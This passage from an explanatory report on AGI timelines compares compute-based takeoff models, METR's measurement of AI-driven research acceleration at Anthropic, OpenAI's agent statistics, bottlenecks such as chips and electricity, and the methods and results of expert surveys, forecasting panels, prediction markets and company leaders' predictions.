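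Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept the comparison with the brain but let AI speed up its own development. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. With Davidson's settings, the model projected AGI in 2040.

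Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson's settings assumed. With newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The comparison with the brain is also much less useful now that forecasters can measure how well AI does real tasks and how quickly that improves. The project considers these measurements better evidence of how much computation AGI needs.

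GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, is closer to Davidson's. It bases the computing power required on the human brain, automates tasks gradually and gives 2034 with its median settings. It also includes the wider economy, where the returns from automating work pay for more chips, so it is more useful for studying economic growth than what happens inside an AI company. The AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy and automated hardware research but represents software research in more detail.

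| Model | What sets the requirement | Research that AI speeds up | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a brain-like system | None | 2050, transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | Training a brain-like system | Software and hardware | 2040, AGI |
| GATE, 2025 | Training a brain-like system | Software and hardware | 2034, AGI |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Coding uplift, time horizons and revenue | Software only | November 2027 to January 2030, Automated Coder |

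The last row refers to an easier milestone than the others, so the table exaggerates how much sooner the AI Futures Project expects AGI.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model's main inputs are the leading AI company's computing power, some of which goes to training and some to experiments, and the number of human researchers it employs. The model calculates how fast software improves from these inputs and the work done by AI. It then multiplies software efficiency by training computation to get effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is.

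The model starts with coding, which it treats as a large collection of tasks of different difficulty. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves. The last few tasks have a large effect on speed. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the uplift, or the factor by which coding speeds up, would be 1 / (1 − share). Automating half of the tasks would double the speed, but reaching Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder would require automating 95%. A company whose AI can do nine tasks in ten may therefore still have a long way to go, and how long depends on whether the remaining tasks are slightly or much harder than the others.

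In the August 2026 revision, the forecasters enter the present uplift and how quickly the benefit is doubling. From these, the model calculates how capable an Automated Coder has to be, then uses the growth of effective compute to estimate when AI will reach that level.

The next step is research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Once a company can write more experiments than it has the computing power to run, faster coding helps less and less, but better taste still gets more out of each experiment. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimates that a top researcher's choice of experiment is worth about four times a median researcher's.

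A simplified formula shows how the feedback from better AI competes with the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

yearly growth rate of software efficiency = k × research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Here k is a constant, and β measures how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose β is 1 and research effort has been growing fast enough for software efficiency to rise sixfold a year. If AI then permanently doubles that effort, software progress at first runs twice as fast, but researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so the speed-up fades. In the long run, software is twice as efficient as it would have been, a lead of less than five months.

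The project's earlier model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, left this out and implicitly assumed that doubling the effort would double the pace forever. The forecasters corrected the mistake in December 2025.

For progress to keep speeding up, AI's contribution has to grow faster than the problems get harder. The project tests this by imagining that AI has fully automated research and that only its research taste continues to improve, with no extra computing power. With Lifland's median settings in December, progress slowed down, with each doubling of research speed taking 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17%, each took less than 70% as long as the last. At 70%, an infinite series of doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first doubling. In reality, the doublings would stop as AI approached the limits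 of what software and hardware can do.

The August revision also includes the time needed for retraining. A company has to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and a discovery made halfway through a training run may have to wait for the next one. Accounting for this delay makes very fast acceleration less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which tests how well AI chooses experiments. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where a computer can check the outcome.

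### The forecasters' current dates

The August dates for an Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* include each forecaster's personal corrections to the model's output and apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The last column comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Median at the end of 2025 |
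|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Late 2029 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | No forecast |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Early 2032 |

Over eight months, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast about two years earlier. They made most of this change in the first quarter, when the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

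The three agree fairly closely on the earliest plausible dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's latest plausible dates are forty years apart, even though both use the same model. They can't use it to settle their disagreement about how likely AI progress is to stall.

The forecasters also estimate the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, which they define as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this gap was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years. Adding these gaps to their August medians gives superintelligence in spring 2029 for Kokotajlo and at the start of 2032 for Lifland. Top-expert-dominating AI would arrive somewhat earlier. These sums are rough because medians don't add exactly and the gap estimates predate the August changes.

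### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, analysing scores of unreleased models, training records and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be close to 1.3 or 3 times.

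According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the present speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. That implies a large change in software progress. In the illustrative example above, software progress would have to run about 2.8 times as fast for total progress to double, assuming computation keeps growing 4-fold a year and the index rises by a fixed number of points per order of magnitude of effective compute.

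There are several reasons to be cautious about the measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analyses gave speed-ups of between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

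Even so, the findings surprised people who had studied the question closely. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

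The employees' estimate that AI made them 12 times as productive is much weaker evidence. METR collected it partly from informal polls on Slack, where people answer with little thought. And a company doesn't progress 12 times as fast just because each employee works 12 times as fast. In April, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making all staff work four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.75.

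### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's to separate the two:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. Labour alone would need to be 6.4 times as productive to make software progress 2.8 times as fast. If the company also had 2.8 times as much research computing power, labour would only need to be 2.8 times as productive.

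Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had every reason to increase the computing power it used for experiments, because that computing power becomes more valuable when researchers can test more ideas. Counting the increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding on training computation doesn't rule out such an increase, because the computing power used for experiments can grow at a different rate from that used to train the final models.

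One could also credit AI with some of the extra computing power, since the company bought it to make use of faster researchers. But the distinction matters for a forecast because better AI can make labour more productive very quickly, whereas more research computing power requires buying chips or taking them away from customers and final training runs. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would slow the feedback loop considerably, and so would a law limiting research computing power.

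### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, but the company's figures suggest a smaller effect on the overall pace than at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 working days of agent time per day, 11 times as much as in May.

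Among broad types of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate was only 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. These are averages over the tasks researchers chose to give the agents, so some of the improvement since March could be due to researchers choosing different tasks.

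The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. Besides the 40% of headcount already mentioned, the median answer to a separate question was 30% of their team's computing power. Putting these answers into Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much agents speed up software progress:

- Giving up 30% of computing power: 1 / 0.7^0.45 = 1.17 times.
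- Giving up 40% of headcount: 1 / 0.6^0.55 = 1.32 times.

Both are far below the 2.8 times in the Anthropic example. OpenAI's internal capability index is rising 1.17 times as fast as Epoch's public one, which matches the first figure, but the two cover different periods, so the match may be a coincidence. The staff were also answering a hypothetical question, and three months is too short for a team to feel the full effect of losing good research. Still, if the speed-up at OpenAI were as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, we would expect the staff to give up more to keep it.

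People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers attributed all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff generally thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. P-Zero's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because choosing the next experiment for a well-defined problem is easier than deciding which problem a company should spend a year on. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

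### What could slow the loop

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Forecasts to 2041 also have to account for limits that might not matter over a single year.

Some steps can't be run in parallel, however many agents a company has. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, including four spent waiting for a model to train. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take four weeks, making it at most 2.5 times faster. Companies could shorten the wait by running smaller experiments or doing research that needs less computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects tasks that are hard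 to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' work, and that computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Halstead allows for unknown delays of this kind by adding a 25% chance that the step from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes at least six months.

Extra AI labour also has diminishing returns. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* compares research to picking fruit, where each generation of AI quickly takes what it can reach, then slows down. On a loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could make about as much progress on an optimisation problem as a month of professional effort would before they got stuck. Adding more copies of the same agent then helped little. If this holds for AI research in general, progress jumps when a new model arrives, and the time between models limits its pace.

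Training data could be another obstacle. The AI Futures Model assumes data improves in line with algorithms, and Lifland thinks modelling it separately would probably make the forecast dates a little later. AI-generated data works best where a computer can check it. Halstead is more concerned about whether researchers can trust their agents. If the agents' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill, people will still have to check their work, and coding uplift will grow more slowly.

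Chips and electricity set the clearest physical limit, and they are slower to expand than software because companies have to build factories, data centres and power stations. If computation grew 4-fold a year for ten years, it would increase about a million-fold. Even if chips became 100 times as energy-efficient, AI would need about 10,000 times as much electricity as it uses now. AI already uses more than a ten-thousandth of the world's electricity, so it would need more than the world's entire present supply. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year instead, AI would need about 95 times as much electricity as it uses now, which is conceivable but would require an enormous building programme.

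Growth in computation is therefore likely to slow well before 2041. If powerful AI doesn't arrive before this slowdown, each later year will bring less progress unless software makes up the difference. This is one reason for a forecast to have both an early median and a long tail of much later dates. AI that designs chips and runs factories could raise these limits. Halstead thinks that accounting for this would make it quite unlikely that top-expert-dominating AI arrives more than five years after an Automated Coder.

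### Which assumption moves the date most

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much a forecast depends on the model's structure. With Lifland's settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted it in December 2031. The first three rows below account for most of that difference. The other rows come from Kokotajlo's December settings and from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

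| Change in the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experimental computing power counted as an input | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Time horizons double at a steady rate instead of speeding up | 5 years later |
| Full effect of varying how much easier each doubling gets | From 2028 to 2049 |

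The shape of the time-horizon curve matters far more than anything else in the table, but it is one of the hardest things to measure. If each doubling is slightly harder than the last, the horizon may take decades to reach the required length. METR therefore recommended more direct measures, such as uplift.

METR's simpler model leaves out time horizons and treats engineering and research taste as a single skill. It predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, so a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on the disputed time-horizon curve. But the model dates from February 2026, before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic.

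Sarma and colleagues recommend that people outside the forecasting groups test these models as critically as others test climate and economic models. The error in the *AI 2027* model is a good argument for this. The forecasters hadn't realised that their way of calculating progress relied on the assumption that research doesn't get harder.

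## Asking experts, forecasters and company leaders

The trend lines and models described so far come from a few small groups, who choose many inputs by judgement. Surveys collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, who can allow for obstacles missing from the models. But most of these people have never built a forecast, and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

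### How AI Impacts collects its answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 survey and similar ones in 2016, 2022 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, it invites every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading venues, six of them since 2023. The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress", and the project pays participants. In 2023 about 15% of those invited took part. The project assigns questions at random, so if two wordings get very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the cause, not who saw it.

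Half of the respondents estimate how likely a milestone is within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 40 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two sets of answers should roughly agree, but they don't. The table shows median answers from 2023, taken from a reanalysis of the survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

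| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Respondents who were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely gave a date 20 years away. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years put it at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Asking for probabilities produced later dates throughout the survey, including for single occupations such as retail salesperson.

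### Merging thousands of answers

Each respondent gives only three points, so the analysts fit a curve to them to estimate the probability for other years. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, whose two adjustable values let it pass through two of the points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that match all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

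The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years themselves is hopeless, because a few people enter enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Grace and her co-authors instead took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median. The following example, with five invented forecasters, shows how the two differ:

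| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2041 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| By 2100 | 20% | 60% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

For the early years, most people give low probabilities, and a confident minority pulls the mean up. For later years, a few sceptics pull it down. The real survey shows the same pattern, so a chart of means shows a higher probability over the next fifteen years than a chart of medians.

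A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more influence. If two people answer 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. If the first answer falls to 0.1%, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many of the researchers answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer like that forces the geometric mean to the same extreme. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

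### The dates from four surveys

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates given below for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
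|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | — | — |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024. The forecast wait for full automation also fell. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 100 years. By 2023, the answer to a similar question was 70 years.

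The newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate everything METR measured at Anthropic and nearly all the agents now in use. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, so the same researchers would probably give an earlier date today, but we can only guess how much earlier.

### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

Since jobs consist of tasks, a consistent forecaster would give HLMI and full automation of labour nearly the same date. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain why its dates for the two are so far apart.

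The questions differ in a few ways besides their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The full-automation question comes after questions about particular occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just thought about when a machine could replace a surgeon will probably go on to think about the hardest jobs. The HLMI question's phrase "every task" is more abstract, and may lead computer scientists to think mostly of tasks done at a computer. If so, their HLMI dates allow too little time for automating physical work, which the definition includes.

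The gap has a large effect on a forecast to 2041. According to Adamczewski, the mean forecast gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and a 20% chance of full automation by 2051. Drawing straight lines between the known points gives about a 39% chance of HLMI by 2041 and 13% of full automation. A writer can therefore make the same survey sound urgent or relaxed by choosing which result to quote. Adamczewski found that, of seven articles that gave an arrival date from the survey, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both.

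Adamczewski's solution was to pool the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both questions are imperfect measures of the same belief. But many respondents may have had no settled belief, in which case 2073 is just a midpoint between two reactions to wording. Respondents also disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of the pooled answers were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

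### What the expert panel expects

Unlike these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the same people answer new questions every month, and they can see how their earlier answers turned out. It began in 2025 with about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also had 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

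Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 of the participating experts and superforecasters had also answered the first wave. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The median expert's forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and a straight line from there gives 24% by 2041.

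These dates look late compared with the panel's forecasts for software. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four and a half months, it would grow from eight hours to a work-year in three years. Yet both groups expect AGI about two decades after the eight-hour task. They must think either that the trend will slow sharply or that AGI requires a great deal that software tasks don't test.

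The panel also gave higher probabilities when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact instead of AGI. The question used the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach at least level 9 by 2040, while their AGI answers imply about 22% by the same year. Level 9 is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. AI could also transform society without beating professionals in every occupation. The higher figure is probably the better measure of the panel's view of transformative AI.

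### Forecasting a vote

The panel's AGI dates depend on a vote of its own members. There is no agreed test for AGI, and a vote at least produces a definite answer. But respondents then have to forecast other people's opinions as well as the technology.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a system meeting the definition will exist by 2039, but only a 40% chance that most of the panel will have accepted it by then if it does. The expert's correct answer for 2039 is then 20%, not 50%. Experts already disagree about existing systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and about 22% said that AGI was already here, by an easier definition than the panel's. The panel has planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, so respondents also have to imagine who would be voting in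 2050.

People can easily mistake a forecast of a vote for a probability, as happened with an earlier question. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

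That report contained two mistakes. Panelists would choose the closest of three descriptions, so even a unanimous vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that AI had cured cancer. The report also treated a share of votes as a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, despite seeing no chance of a majority. An expert who sees a 46% chance that exactly half of the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will should also answer 23%, because 46% of one half is 23%. So an answer of 23% is compatible with any chance from zero to 46% that at least half of the panel will choose "rapid".

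Readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected its text within weeks, but the original version had already spread. In December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance". The wave 8 question does ask for a probability, so it avoids this mistake.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. It combines them into a community forecast, in which recent answers count for more, and scores people on their accuracy. Its main AGI question asks when a single system will do all of the following:

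- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a human
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, using robotic hardware
- score at least 90% on average across a large set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the community expected this milestone, which the article calls "strong" AGI, in about November 2033. The figure is secondhand and the source is weak, but it fits with the report by Sarma and colleagues that prediction markets point to the 2030s. They also note that Metaculus users once expected AGI in 50 years and by 2025 expected it in about five, even on questions that include robotics. The ABC Money figure suggests that the expected date has since moved somewhat later.

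The criteria are more precise than most definitions of AGI, but they don't measure whether a system can do people's jobs. The exam and programming requirements are now easy for leading systems, so the date depends mainly on the model car and the Turing test. A system that could do all office work would still fail if it weren't connected to a good enough robot hand, while one that met all four criteria could still be unable to run a project for a month.

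In real-money prediction markets, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and its price serves as a rough probability. Long-range markets often have few traders, so one confident buyer can move the price a long way. Traders also have to lock up their money for years. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2040 is worth only about 58 cents now, even to someone who is certain of winning. Metaculus avoids this problem because its users risk no money, but they have little reason to keep updating a forecast that the site may not score until the 2030s.

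### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leaders at the top laboratories, among others, expected AGI between 2027 and 2030. ABC Money's list from March gives Dario Amodei of Anthropic's estimate as 2026 to 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind's as three to five years. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

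Company leaders have reasons to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that seems about to build AGI than in one that might take thirty years, and ambitious researchers would rather work there. Early dates also help justify spending on data centres long before the revenue arrives. There is also a selection effect, because someone who expected AGI in 2080 would be unlikely to found a company to build it.

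Money doesn't explain everything company leaders say. In the same month as Brockman's hint, Amodei publicly called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing his own company's pace. Leaders also see models months before anyone else and know how much computing power they have ordered. But their statements are hardest to use because they seldom come with a definition, a probability and a test. Brockman's hint, for example, doesn't commit him to anything an outsider could check.

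### The groups compared

| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027, 80% by 2110 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 10% by 2037, 20% by 2051 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | — |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | — |
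| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, panel's version, if before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, panel's version, if before 2100 | 2047 | — |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | "Strong" AGI | November 2033 | — |
| Researchers in the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 | 22% say it exists, 4% say never |
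| Company leaders | Early 2026 | AGI, by their own definitions | 2027 to 2030 | — |

Differences between the milestones explain only part of this. The panel's AGI excludes manual work, which should make it easier to achieve than HLMI, and the panel answered more than a year after the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the researchers' date. The need for a vote may account for some of the gap, and the rest probably reflects who is on the panel.

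The spread for the panel's experts is also narrower than the real range of opinion. It consists of median answers, so it shows how unsure a typical expert is but not how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

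### Who gets asked

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm, though its criticism concerned how dangerous AI is rather than when it will arrive. AI Impacts has checked for such a bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than other respondents. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

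The shortage of people from the leading companies may matter more. These companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on, so the survey probably has too few of their staff. The panel also has too few, with only 20 of its experts working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when it launched.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Researchers at universities were clearly more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the five leading companies. The panel's comparison showed almost no difference between computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The two findings are compatible because three-quarters of the panel's industry group worked outside those five companies. Adding more company staff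 to the surveys would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but it would also add more people with a financial interest in the answer.

Metaculus has the opposite problem, since its forecasters volunteer. People who volunteer to forecast AI probably follow it more closely than the average researcher, and are probably more inclined to think it will be important.

### Whether short-term skill carries over

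Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that had answers within months or a couple of years. Some of their skills should help with any forecast, such as finding comparable past cases, avoiding overconfidence and changing their minds when the evidence changes. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts did.

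Other forecasting habits may not carry over to AI. Forecasters in a tournament usually do well to assume that things will stay roughly the same, because most governments don't fall and few wars start in a given year. That assumption works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had expected it only slightly too early.

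A good record of predicting next year's test scores is also only partial evidence that someone can predict AGI. Two people can agree that AI will manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028 and still disagree by thirty years about when AGI will arrive, because only one of them thinks the same methods will solve all the remaining problems. Their forecasts for 2028 can't show which of them is right. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Measuring calibration takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, and powerful AI can't provide enough of them because it will arrive at most once.

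## Judging whether today's methods need fundamental additions

Some forecasters give late dates for powerful AI because they expect today's methods to hit a problem that more computing power alone won't solve. If they are right, someone will have to invent a fundamental addition to those methods before powerful AI can arrive.

This claim is testable only if it specifies a milestone, a set of methods and a limit on resources. One version is that developers using only the methods of December 2026, with all the computing power they can afford by 2041, will not build AI that meets the expert panel's definition of AGI. The date of the methods matters because critics in 2023 were talking about systems that had not been trained to reason at length. The milestone matters because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) must be able to do physical work, while an Automated Coder need not.

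To show that today's methods need fundamental additions, a critic has to identify something AI can't do, then show that the milestone can't be reached without that ability and that larger versions of the same systems won't acquire it. For example, language models, unlike people, don't permanently change when someone talks to them, but a searchable record of every conversation might serve the same purpose.

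### How big an addition

People use the word "breakthrough" for changes of very different sizes.

| Size | What changes | Past example | Proposed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Data, settings or efficiency within the existing stages | Networks that use only some of their parts for each word | Room for much longer inputs |
| New training stage | The same kind of network learns in a further way | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Training that continues while people use the system |
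| New architecture | The design of the network | The transformer | Mamba, a design that handles long inputs more cheaply |
| Different foundation | What the system learns from, or whether it is a neural network at all | Neural networks replacing hand-written rules | Learning only from experience, or searching for symbolic programs |

Genewein and colleagues divide this range into "evolutions" of current methods, which a large research community is already working on, and "paradigm shifts", which are completely new architectures or training procedures. They report a fairly broad consensus that the standard recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and reasoning with frozen values won't reach human-level AGI. They think some evolutions will be necessary, and that paradigm shifts would probably come only after the evolutions reach their limits. They consider paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict.

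Their line between an evolution and a shift is blurry, since they count robust internal world models as an evolution but explicit representations of world models as a possible shift. But the distinction explains how someone can think both that scaling won't be enough and that AGI is three years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds roughly both views. He said in late 2025 that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI, but that it would probably also take one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarises eight interviews from January 2026 with Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Yann LeCun and others. Interviewees mentioned continual learning, planning over long periods, world models and robustness as missing abilities.

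Opinion surveys rarely distinguish between small and large additions. The best-known result comes from the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report by the main American AI society. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. An expert who expected one new training stage to produce AGI by 2029 would have given the same answer as one who expected neural networks to fail entirely. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough, but almost no evidence of how long they thought the additional work would take.

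In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but it didn't include the answers in its article on the results. The panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive still show that a typical expert expects something to delay it past 2040.

### Whether the reasoning models of 2024 were an addition

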